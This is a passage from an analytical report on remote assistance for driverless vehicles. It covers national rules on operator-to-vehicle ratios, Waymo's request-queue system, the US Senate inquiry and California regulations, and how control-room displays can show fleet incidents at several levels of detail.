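China set the clearest limit on the number of vehicles per operator. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) required companies to have at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis running without staff on board. These taxis could operate only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. Buses and less automated taxis had to carry a member of staff, as did trucks in principle.

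Safety officers had to understand the technology, traffic law and their vehicles' routes, and be able to take control in an emergency. Companies had to retrain them promptly whenever the driving functions changed. But the guidelines did not limit shift length, include a measure of workload, or specify whether a remote officer had to watch all three vehicles continuously. Coventry's participants intervened too readily with the same number of vehicles, although their job was narrower than a Chinese safety officer's.

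The limit no longer seems to hold in practice, though its legal status is unclear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had seen no final version by October 2025. An industry newsletter quoted on the website Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened, but the quoted passage includes no reference to a document that changed it. According to the same newsletter, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai gave its ratio as 20 vehicles per remote operator on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025.

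A change in the job may explain part of the difference. Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that Pony.ai's operators never control a vehicle directly. The guidelines, however, describe people who can take over in a critical situation. Someone who may have to take control at any moment can cover fewer vehicles than someone who responds to requests from stopped ones.

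The rules around the guidelines are also changing. Shenzhen's revised regulations took effect in July 2026 and opened the way for driverless taxis throughout the city (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). A mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems will follow in July 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

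German law sets requirements for the person who supervises automated vehicles, but no ratio of vehicles to supervisors. According to a report from BASt, the federal highway research institute, the Road Traffic Act provides for a *Technical Supervisor* who gives remote assistance to highly automated vehicles. The supervisor must be a human who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the automated driving system. A 2022 ordinance also required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Schwindt and colleagues read the draft law as requiring supervisors to notice a vehicle's fault message or request, but not to watch every vehicle permanently. They reported that two companies, Ottopia and Einride, each assumed ten vehicles per employee. They also called for the ratio to be calculated carefully to avoid both overload and boredom.

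Japan has allowed driverless services under a permit since April 2023. The company running the service must train its staff and appoint a supervisor, who may work on board or remotely. A remote supervisor must check that the equipment for receiving pictures and sound is working, and end automated operation if it fails. The law does not cap how many vehicles one supervisor may have.

Britain has a guide to the human side of remote operation, BSI Flex 1887, whose second version appeared in January 2025. Such guides are voluntary. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell cite it for a definition of remote monitoring, and observe that standards in this field have focused on defining and categorising types of remote operation. Shared definitions help people compare jobs, but a manager cannot tell from them when an operator has too much to do.

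Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since March 2025, includes rules for remote supervision. Sauvain describes a study for the Swiss roads office that examined what skills operators should have, how to screen out false alarms, and how much delay still allows a person to drive remotely. There are no agreed international standards for training, licensing or assessing operators, according to Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*.

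Companies set their own training. New operators at Pony.ai have about a month of classroom and practical training, then typically spend six months under one-to-one supervision. They also have to learn local roads and pick-up points, which one trainee memorised by drawing maps. This is substantial preparation, but a competitor could offer much less without breaking any international standard.

### A fixed number or a test

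The main objection to a fixed ratio is that it limits the number of vehicles, while operators tire from the work those vehicles generate. Suppose that ten robotaxis each request help once an hour and each request takes a minute, giving the operator ten minutes of work an hour. If roadworks raise the rate to four requests an hour and each takes three minutes, the same ten vehicles generate two hours of work every hour, so a limit of ten that was wastefully low before the roadworks becomes dangerously high.

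Rudin and colleagues therefore reject any single ratio of vehicles to operators for all control rooms and describe two ways to find a suitable one. A company can start from the operator's workload, estimating the cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech demands of the job and measuring how much of the time they exceed what a person can manage. If overload is too frequent, the company gives each operator fewer vehicles. The difficulty is deciding how much overload is acceptable, which requires analysing the harm it could cause.

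The alternative is to test the whole operation, as the US aviation regulator does with commercial drones. The company proposes a number of aircraft per pilot and must demonstrate safe operation at that ratio across different routes, distances and weather conditions. If the tests produce no failures, it may use the ratio. Rudin and colleagues suggest that vehicle companies could also raise their ratio gradually until failures appear, then set the limit near that point. A limit that close to failure leaves little margin for an event the tests did not include, such as a citywide power cut.

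Finding the right test also requires knowing which situations operators will face. In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) argue that data on real scenarios is critical for designing workstations and understanding what operators can do.

Supporters of a fixed ratio can reply that outsiders can check it. An inspector needs a count of the vehicles in service and a list of the operators on duty, whereas checking a workload limit requires measurements that the company makes and may not want to share. China's guidelines made the vehicle count easier to check by requiring vehicles to send their operating status to local authorities in real time.

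A simple ratio can also be useful when cases vary. Patients differ at least as much as robotaxis, yet hospital research that Rudin and colleagues cite found the highest mortality when each nurse had eight patients, the most in the comparison. Mortality fell as nurses had fewer patients, while costs rose. Another study they cite measured the work that intensive-care patients required and found that survival dropped significantly above a certain workload. The hospital evidence therefore supports setting limits, but it doesn't settle whether to base them on the number of patients or the amount of work.

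Wong reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker, far below the 20 that Pony.ai gave for its own operators, but the two figures may cover different companies and jobs. A company could also make its ratio look better by moving passenger calls to another team or counting parked vehicles. A regulator who wants comparable figures has to specify which staff, vehicles and hours to count.

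The effect of a limit on vehicles per operator also depends on how the control room distributes work. If each operator has assigned vehicles, an inspector can tell from a limit of three how many scenes that person has to follow. If operators share a queue, no vehicle is assigned to anyone until it requests help, so the same limit would determine how many people the company employs per shift, but not how many vehicles each of them is dealing with.

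## The case for answering requests instead of watching

At Waymo, Aurora and Tesla, remote assistance operators share a queue of questions instead of each watching their own vehicles. When a vehicle's software detects uncertainty, it sends a question to the queue. An operator answers it and waits for the next one, which will probably come from a different vehicle. Operators therefore don't have to divide their attention among a dozen video feeds.

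Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects comparing Waymo's operators to aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher monitors a flight for the whole journey and the operators do not monitor cars at all. Aurora does compare its operators to dispatchers, but to the kind who advise human truck drivers from an office.

When operators answer requests instead of watching, their workload depends on the number of requests and only indirectly on the number of vehicles. An operator watching thirty cars has thirty streets to check even when every car is driving normally, while one who answers requests has nothing to check until a car has a problem. The same staff can therefore support a larger fleet as the software improves. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars' requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that it expected the decline to continue. Motional reported that unusual stationary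 obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, though this shows a change in the mix of requests, not how far the total has fallen.

### A Waymo request from start to finish

Waymo's letter to the senator gives the fullest account of the request process. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it may send a request even if it could confidently proceed alone. Waymo regards this as an extra safeguard.

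Software then matches the request with a free operator certified for that kind of question. Each operator's account gives access only to the tools their certificate covers.

While a car waits for an operator to answer its request, it keeps working on the problem. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an operator answers. For example, if a car requests help because it cannot determine whether a van is parked or waiting, the van may move off before the operator answers.

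If the question is still open, the operator studies the scene and replies. Waymo puts the average time from request to reply at "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions. The car can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the operator proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

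The operator returns to the pool as soon as the exchange is over. If a whole control room loses its connection, software sends its work to another room. A car that loses contact with every control room can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per operator. This is far more than the three per safety officer in China's guidelines, but the two ratios describe different jobs, because no Waymo operator has 43 cars to look after.

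The figures are easier to interpret as operator time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were providing about 400,000 rides a week, so the operators had at most 106 seconds for each ride. The actual time must be lower because operators spend some of their time waiting, and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions.

If a typical answer took 30 seconds, this budget would cover three or four answers per ride, and the work would be relentless. But the published figures are also consistent with operators answering one question every five rides and waiting more than 90% of the time, which might be dull.

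The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026, although *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) had noted a month earlier that Waymo keeps the exact figures private. Waymo adjusts its staffing to the number of requests it expects in each city at each time of day, so the ratio of the October fleet to the February staff, about 60 cars per operator, would be misleading.

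A shared pool also depends on cars needing help at different times, which they did not during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### Delays, shifts and breaks

The seven companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey uneven accounts of working conditions. The table combines their letters with the transmission delays his office collected, some through follow-up questions.

| Company | One-way transmission delay | Shifts and breaks |
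|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week; lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work; 10 minutes' break for every 75 worked, plus lunch |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Typically 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks and lunch; at most five days in a row |
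| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Typically nine-hour shifts; operators log out when they need a break |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | Regular breaks and lunch, lengths not given |

In remote assistance, a tenth of a second of delay matters much less than the time a person takes to think, although the senator's office criticised Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas operators. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 35 centimetres during a delay of 250 milliseconds, and another 14 metres if the operator then takes ten seconds to understand the scene and reply. When the car checks the scene at the moment of moving, it has to account for movement during both the delay and the operator's response time.

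The differences in working hours may matter more. An Aurora operator's shift is more than four hours longer than the active working day at Tesla or May Mobility. Aurora trains its operators to manage fatigue and lets them report it without penalty, while May Mobility's operators answer a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober. Waymo's arrangement is the most flexible, since logging out removes an operator from the pool at once and software reassigns the work. But it relies on operators to notice when they are tired. None of the companies published error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether twelve hours is too long for this work.

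To limit overload, Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more operators, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to the public. This lets it respond to actual workload, whereas setting a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles requires predicting how much help the fleet will need.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with operators abroad. About half of its operators worked from two cities in the Philippines, and the rest from Arizona and Michigan. The senior Event Response Team was entirely in the United States. The overseas operators held Philippine driving licences and were trained in the road rules where the cars drive. The senator's office considered this insufficient. Its concern matters for speed as well as legality, because a person who has never driven in a city may take longer to recognise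 what is unusual about a street there.

### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles request help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies count sessions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its driving system, since most requests end without advice.

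Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, since a car that sends them often as a precaution may be safer than one that rarely does. But it could have published how many requests an operator actually answered and how long those answers took. Multiplying the two would show how busy operators are, and so whether the job is relentless or dull. Waymo also withheld its internal ratios of operators to vehicles, its operating manuals and its detailed incident logs. Motional was more forthcoming about incidents and reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part.

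Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also promised a bill setting standards for operators' location and qualifications, transmission delays and reporting.

### New rules in California and Washington

California has moved faster than the federal government. On 28 April 2026, its motor vehicle department adopted regulations that include licensing and training requirements for remote assistants (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Assistants must also be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from emergency crews (California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous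 Vehicle Regulations* (2026)). The department confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so Waymo can keep its operators in the Philippines.

Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have situation awareness of the vehicle. This requirement is hard to meet when operators do not follow a vehicle until it sends a request. If a police officer calls about a car that has not sent one, the operator has to find the car and understand the scene while the officer waits.

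The regulations replaced reports of when a vehicle's self-driving mode had to be switched off with reports of *immobilisations*. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A stop does not count if an operator's advice gets the car moving again. Regulators will therefore learn how often remote assistance fails to free a car, but not how often cars need it.

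Another California law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. *No Driver, No Oversight*, from Senator Cortese's office, promoted the bill as a way to stop one person monitoring dozens of vehicles. An early version required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, which for Waymo's February fleet would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, objected that this ratio ignored the difference between driving and assisting and was unrelated to how often vehicles request help.

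Instead of a ratio, the final law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Every car that needs a connection will therefore have one, but that helps little if no operator is free. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States, but the summary mentions no such requirement for assistants.

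The federal government had no standard for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a bill on driverless trucks that a House of Representatives committee approved in May 2026. The bill would set up a group whose recommendations would include how many trucks one remote person may be responsible for. It would also count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time under the rules that limit truckers' hours. It covers remote assistants only if they perform part of the driving, which Aurora maintains its operators never do. In July, the government was still working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026).

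### From watching to understanding quickly

Answering requests removes several demands that make people lose track of many traffic streams. Operators do not have to scan screens, follow moving dots or stay alert for hours in case one of thirty cars gets into trouble. They deal with one car at a time, so they are less likely to confuse two cars, although they may still have the previous answer in mind when a similar question arrives.

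In exchange, operators who answer requests have to understand each scene from scratch. An operator who had been watching the robotaxi at the cones would have seen the work crew arrive, close the left lane and wave a van through. One who receives the request has to work this out from a few camera views and a short replay, then judge what the crew will do next. Any operator needs these same three parts of situation awareness, but this one has only seconds to build them.

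Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that operators may not have time to gain situational awareness when a request arrives at short notice. He gives no measurement of how long it takes. The time available also varies widely. An operator can take a minute with little disruption if the car has stopped safely in a quiet street, but if it is blocking a junction, the same minute holds up everyone behind it.

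Employers can add to the pressure. Waymo judges its operators on both speed and accuracy, and Motional measures how long its operators take to connect and resolve a request. Companies have good reason to want quick answers, but an operator who knows they are being timed may skip the replay. Waymo counters this by withdrawing an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requiring retraining. Whether that makes operators more careful or just more anxious would depend on how often it happens.

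A precise request, such as asking which lane the cones close, saves the operator from working out why the car stopped. But it also directs their attention to the cones, which may increase the risk of inattentional blindness to anything else in the picture. No one appears to have tested this with real requests, but the possible risk is a reason to show operators the whole scene before they answer.

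Cars resolve most requests themselves, so a question may also disappear while an operator is still studying it. This wastes some of the operator's effort and may lead them to expect that the car will usually manage without help. They could then become less thorough, much as luggage screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

### When the vehicle does not know it needs help

A queue contains only the problems that vehicles have detected. Koopman's first safety concern is that the automated driving system must be able to detect when it needs to call for help.

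His example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging them about 20 feet (6 metres). It had sent a crash alert to its control room but did not wait for a reply, because its software had misclassified the crash.

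California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars in the state without a human driver.

More or faster operators would not have prevented the dragging, because the car did not give them a chance to intervene. Even if the car had waited for an operator, that might not have been enough. Koopman imagines that the car had paused and an operator, with only cameras and sound to go on, had told it to pull over without noticing the pedestrian. He suggests that few people would have held the operator blameless.

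The companies reply that their vehicles do not depend on remote help to be safe. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality. Waymo wrote that its cars avoid collisions by themselves and that requests are not meant for that purpose. In 2025, Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. The auditors examined training, day-to-day practice and whether the work met the industry's definition of assistance.

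These replies address a missing or bad answer, but not a car that has misunderstood its situation and is confident enough to act. Waymo told the senator that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed it. That is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again. But the Cruise car also pulled over after a collision, and doing so is safe only if the software can detect a person under the car.

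Waymo's crash record is better evidence. Over its first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This total includes any crashes in which a car should have asked for help and did not, so such failures cannot be common enough to cancel out the advantage. The record does not show how many of these crashes there were, or whether asking more often would have prevented them.

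A car that asks for help more often also sends operators more unnecessary questions. Suppose a car meets 1,000 puzzling scenes, ten of which are dangerous for it to handle alone, and distinguishes these from the harmless ones with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3.3. If it asks for help in 90% of the dangerous scenes, it will also ask in about 22 of the harmless ones. To catch 99% of the dangerous scenes with the same software, it would have to lower its criterion and ask in about 163 harmless ones. Operators would get several times as many questions, nearly all of them unnecessary.

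A car's ability to reject advice also protects it less than the companies suggest, because it can check a path more easily than a fact. If it requests a traffic light's colour from an operator because it cannot identify the colour itself, it has little to check the answer against. Koopman cites a Waymo robotaxi that drove through a red light in January 2024 after an operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. The later school-bus error also began with an operator's wrong answer.

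Koopman mainly objects that nobody is accountable for such mistakes when companies treat an operator's answer as mere advice. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its computer accepts bad advice. He also thinks that a computer that cannot handle a situation should hand over completely to a qualified human driver, who may need to be in the vehicle. His proposal would give companies a strong reason to improve the questions and the checks, but it would not by itself help a car detect that it is in trouble.

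That problem persists. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Robotaxis had driven into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford (2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*). If they drove in without requesting help, no operator waiting for a request could have stopped them. A person monitoring the fleet might have, but only by watching the right car at the right moment. Software that compares each car's route with the road authority's closure notices could raise the alarm even if neither the car nor an operator detected the closure.

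## The case for displays that show traffic at several levels of detail

Designers of control-room displays argue that much of operators' overload comes from having to work out what is happening from their screens, whether they watch vehicles or wait for requests. A desk may show a camera picture in one window, a fault code in another and a map position in a third, and the operator has to combine them. Suppose a robotaxi reports a blocked path, its camera shows smoke, and the road authority has just announced a closure nearby. Each item is easy to read, but the operator has to realise that all three concern the same fire, and remember two of them while looking at the third.

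Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue in *FleetScape* that many displays for drone fleets split information between camera feeds, instrument panels and flat maps, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture of the fleet.

Designers address this problem through *abstraction*, which replaces raw detail with a description of what it means for the operator's task. For example, "Mill Street closed by fire, one car stuck" is an abstraction of the three items above. It takes a second or two to read, but it may leave out a crucial detail, such as a firefighter waving the car back. Designers therefore want displays with several levels of detail, so that an operator can start from the summary and get to the camera picture quickly.

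### Five levels, from purpose to camera picture

Designers need a description of the work to decide what each level should show. They can produce one with *cognitive work analysis*, a method that grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's research on industrial control rooms. It describes the job's requirements and limits, so that designers do not simply copy the steps people follow with their present equipment. Analysts describe the system and its purpose, the decisions people must make, the strategies open to them, the division of work between people and machines, and the skills each task needs.

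The description of the system takes the form of an *abstraction hierarchy*, which covers the same system at five levels. A hierarchy for a robotaxi fleet might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | During a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carrying passengers safely and promptly without obstructing the city | The fleet must not make the emergency worse |
| Values and priorities | Injuries, access for emergency crews, waiting times, cost | Access for fire engines outranks waiting times |
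| Functions | Choosing routes, picking people up, keeping clear of emergency vehicles, recovering stuck cars | Cars need routes that avoid the street |
| Processes | Detecting obstacles, planning a path, braking, sending data | One car cannot plan a path past a hose |
| Physical objects | Cars, sensors, streets and obstacles, as they appear in camera images | A hose lies across the lane |

Operators can move up a level to see why something matters, or down a level to see how it comes about. An operator who sees the hose can work upwards to conclude that the car cannot plan a path, so it cannot leave the street and may hold up a fire engine. An operator who hears that a fire engine is stuck can follow the same links down to the car and its camera picture.

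Abstraction means showing what the data means, whereas zooming out only shows more cars. A map with 40 dots covers the whole fleet, but the dots are raw data, and the operator still has to work out whether any of the cars is in a fire engine's way. Operators need to be able to switch between one car and many, and between the raw data and its meaning.

Price (2016), in *Human Factors in the Design of Traffic Management Systems*, applied cognitive work analysis to setting up traffic lights. Price also studied how staff manage congestion by observing four British traffic centres, in Bristol, Cardiff, Dorset and Nottingham, and mapping how tasks, people and information were connected. Price argues that developers of the systems used in both kinds of work had historically considered only technical constraints and ignored social factors. This supports the designers' complaint about the cause of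 cluttered displays. But the observations in the four centres describe how people work with their existing systems, and do not test whether another display would help them.

### Making the limits visible

Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente turned the hierarchy into a display design method called *ecological interface design*. "Ecological" refers to the operator's surroundings. The display should show what those surroundings allow and prevent, so that the operator does not have to calculate it.

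Their principles follow from three ways people control a system. People do familiar work almost automatically, so the display should let them act directly on what they see, for instance by dragging a route away from a closed street. They handle problems they recognise by following rules, so each cue should have one consistent meaning, and a closed street should never look like a busy one. When no habit or rule fits, they have to reason from how the system works, so the display should show the hierarchy so that they don't have to keep it in their heads.

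Price built and tested a display of this kind for traffic lights that adjust themselves to the traffic. These lights rely on a model of the queue at each approach, and a specialist has to set the rate at which the model assumes that cars drive off on green. If *Q* cars are waiting, *s* cars leave per second and *a* new ones arrive per second, and both rates are steady, the queue clears after

*t* = *Q*/(*s* − *a*) seconds.

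A queue of 20 cars takes 50 seconds to clear if 0.5 cars leave and 0.1 arrive per second. The specialist times the real queue with a stopwatch and changes *s* until the model's clearing times match the real ones.

The standard tool gives the predicted clearing time as a number. If the number is wrong, the specialist must guess a better departure rate and wait another light cycle to test it. Price's display draws the arriving traffic as a graph and the departure rate as a line that the specialist can move. The line meets the axis at the predicted clearing time, and a mark beside that point shows the observed time. The specialist can try several rates on the same cycle and see what clearing time each would have predicted.

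In Price's first experiment, 12 specialists and 42 novices used the standard tool, an extended version of it and the new display, in varied order. Specialists needed an average of 5.6 cycles with the new display and 9.7 with the standard tool. The main group of 30 novices needed 7.8 and 13.2. The final settings were about equally accurate with all three. A second experiment, with 42 people and queues timed from Bristol's traffic cameras, compared an improved version of the display with the standard tool. The new display again cut the number of cycles by about half.

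However, specialists spent 26 seconds per cycle on the new display, compared with 10 on the standard tool, so their total time at the screen rose from roughly 97 seconds to 146. They would still finish sooner in the street, where each cycle they avoid saves two to four minutes. A robotaxi operator may have no such waiting time to save and may have other vehicles in the queue, so a display that takes longer to study could be worse overall.

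Novices' overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell from 36 to 24 out of 100 with the new display. The specialists' workload did not change reliably, and they found the new display no easier to use than the old one. Changing a control room's displays may therefore help new staff most.

Price's task was routine, but Rasmussen and Vicente were mainly concerned with events that nobody had anticipated. For evidence on unexpected events, Price cites other researchers' experiments. In process control and power generation, people responded faster and more accurately with ecological displays than with traditional ones. In aviation, a display could replace the task of predicting what would happen with the simpler task of seeing it. Situation awareness improved most in unforeseen scenarios, but some traditional displays may work better for events that designers had expected. If the same is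 true of robotaxis, an ecological display would help more with a fire than with a routine request about traffic cones.

### From the whole fleet to one car

In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the standard advice on displaying large amounts of information: begin with an overview, let people zoom in and filter, and supply details on request. A fleet display might open with a map and a short list of problems. Selecting a problem would show the cars involved, and selecting a car would show its camera feeds and technical status.

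Xu and colleagues built a headset display for pilots of drones that inspect buildings. It shows a three-dimensional miniature of the city. The researchers first tried the miniature alone, but found that pilots also needed a stable summary of the whole fleet and a compact list of alerts, so they added a flat map and a text board. In their tests, pilots mostly worked with the miniature, turned to the board when an alert came in, and checked the map when they lost their bearings.

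Designers also have to decide which details to leave out, and the right choice changes during a request for help. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich collected 57 items that a display could show, from speed to oil temperature. Nine experts, four for remote assistance and five for remote driving, rated each item as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages, from normal self-driving through remote help and back again.

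All four experts rated the car's speed, its camera video and who was in control as necessary information during remote assistance. They rated mileage and oil level as irrelevant at every stage. Other ratings changed with the stage, such as that of the indicator lights, which averaged 0.5 while the car drove itself and 1.5 during assistance. Maps and trip information mattered more for assistance than for remote driving, while highlighting of obstacles and traffic signs mattered more for remote driving. With only four experts, the ratings are weak evidence about any single item, but together they make a good case against showing everything all the time.

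#### Maps and video walls

A video wall shows a separate picture for each car, so the operator has to work out how the pictures are related. A map shows immediately that twelve stopped cars are all near the same street. However, it cannot show what a police officer's gesture means, so operators also need pictures, preferably of the few cars that matter at the time. Police operators in Dundee already worked selectively, largely ignoring their video wall and concentrating on the few pictures that mattered.

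Control-centre staff seem to value both video and a map. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, showed 12 professionals from German public-transport control centres a mock-up of a desk for automated shuttles. On a scale from 1 to 5, the staff rated the video screens 4.75 for usefulness and the map 4.64. Their lowest rating for any part of the map was 3.75, for the layer showing traffic density. They wanted to see where each shuttle was and where it would stop next.

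#### Change and uncertainty

A display can counter change blindness by marking what has changed since the operator last looked, such as a door that has opened or a car that has stopped moving. The mark has to stay until the operator has seen it, because someone looking at another screen would miss a brief flash.

The cue can also be something the operator feels, such as a vibration. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* compared visual cues, touch cues and both together for people monitoring autonomous vehicles. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with touch cues, alone or combined with visual cues, than with visual cues only, and reported no extra workload. In a room full of screens, a vibration could direct an operator to a vehicle without giving them more to look at.

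Displays also tend to show vehicle positions more precisely than the data justify. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second when it lost its connection 20 seconds ago, it may now be up to 200 metres from its last known position, assuming it has not sped up. A circle that grows with time shows this uncertainty, which a sharp dot on the map hides.

However, marking uncertainty on a display can add clutter and confuse operators. The drone display coloured its scans of buildings according to how reliable each point was. Several pilots used the scans to see which areas the drones had covered, but one switched them off to reduce clutter, and another confused them with the drones' planned route. The Munich experts rated the vehicle's confidence in its own judgement at only 0.75 for remote assistance, below "nice to have", and the researchers left it out of their display. An operator deciding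 whether to approve a car's plan might still want it. A reasonable compromise is to show uncertainty only when it could change the operator's decision.

#### Finding the way back

An operator who opens one car in detail can lose the overview. In an early version of the drone display, the miniature automatically centred on a selected drone, turned, zoomed in and followed it. This gave pilots control of the drone sooner, but they said it disrupted their awareness of the rest of the mission. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom and a marker above the selected drone. The miniature still hides drones outside the area in view, so the separate map has to show them.

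Operators also need help when they return to a car after a long interruption, because they cannot rely on memory. A display could keep a small card for each unfinished request, with the car's name, the question, the last answer, the time since that answer and a picture from when the operator switched away. Placing that picture beside the live one would show what had changed. The name and the question would also make it harder to give one car an answer meant for another.

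The German mock-up has a simple version of this. It lists new requests separately from those in progress and shows which operator is handling each one. Two of the 12 professionals said they liked this because it made clear who was responsible.

### Twelve alerts from one fire

Grouping related events could reduce cognitive load the most, but it also carries the greatest risk. Suppose an operator is responsible for 40 robotaxis when a fire closes Mill Street. Within a minute, 12 of them report a blocked path.

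If the 12 alerts arrive separately, the operator has to open each one, look at the scene and approve a detour. At 20 seconds each, this takes four minutes. Most of the alerts repeat the information in the first, but the operator cannot know that without opening them. Any requests from the other 28 cars appear among them in the same list.

Software could instead detect that the alerts are close together in place and time and match the road authority's closure notice. The operator would see one event: "Mill Street closed by fire, 12 cars affected". Reading it, checking the proposed detours and approving them all at once might take 30 seconds. The software could also identify which of the other 28 cars are heading for the street and reroute them before they get stuck.

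Suppose that one of the 12 cars has stopped in front of an arriving fire engine. Its alert reads "path blocked", like the other 11. The operator approves the detours and 11 cars drive away, but the twelfth is stuck between a hose in front and the fire engine behind. The operator's screen marks the event "detours approved" and moves it down the list.

Working through twelve separate alerts would have been slow, but the operator would eventually have opened the one for that car, after 110 seconds on average if the list were in random order. With a single grouped event, the operator might not look at that car until the fire brigade telephoned.

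Software that averages the urgency of a group's alerts can make this worse. Suppose it rates each alert from 1 to 5, and gives eleven cars a 2 and the car in front of the fire engine a 5. The average is 2.25, so the group looks like a minor problem.

Designers can reply that this objection applies only to careless grouping. The group should take the rating of its most urgent member, in this case 5. Any car whose situation differs should appear beside the group under its own name, as in "11 cars can take a detour, 1 is blocking a fire engine". The event should stay open until every car is moving again, regardless of what the operator has approved. A car that has stopped sending data should also appear separately, since nobody knows whether it is clear of the street.

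These rules depend on software that can detect which car is different. If the twelfth car has not recognised the fire engine, its data may look like the others'. In that case, the display can use simpler facts, such as which cars are standing on the fire brigade's route or have not moved since the operator approved their detours. It can also include a strip of 12 small camera pictures, which the operator could look through in 24 seconds, at 2 seconds each. Dealing with the whole event would then take under a minute, less than a quarter of the time separate alerts would take.

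The operator might still overlook the fire engine in a small picture. But people are much better at finding something when they know what to look for, as the alley experiment showed. A short instruction above the pictures, such as "check for emergency vehicles", would turn an unexpected object into one the operator is searching for.

Software can also group unrelated alerts. If a passenger collapses in a car one street from the fire, that car's alert arrives at the same time and from nearly the same place as the others. Rider calls and medical alerts should therefore stay outside automatic groups, and operators need a quick way to remove a car from a group. Whether grouping saves effort overall depends on how often the software groups alerts correctly, because an operator who has learned to distrust the groups will open all 12 alerts anyway.

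### Testing the displays with people

The German Aerospace Center developed the shuttle mock-up into a working desk, which Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) tested in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*. Theirs is the most detailed of these experiments on remote assistance, but its participants helped one vehicle at a time. Only the drone pilots had to look after many:

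| Study | People | What they handled at once | Comparison with another display |
|---|---|---|---|
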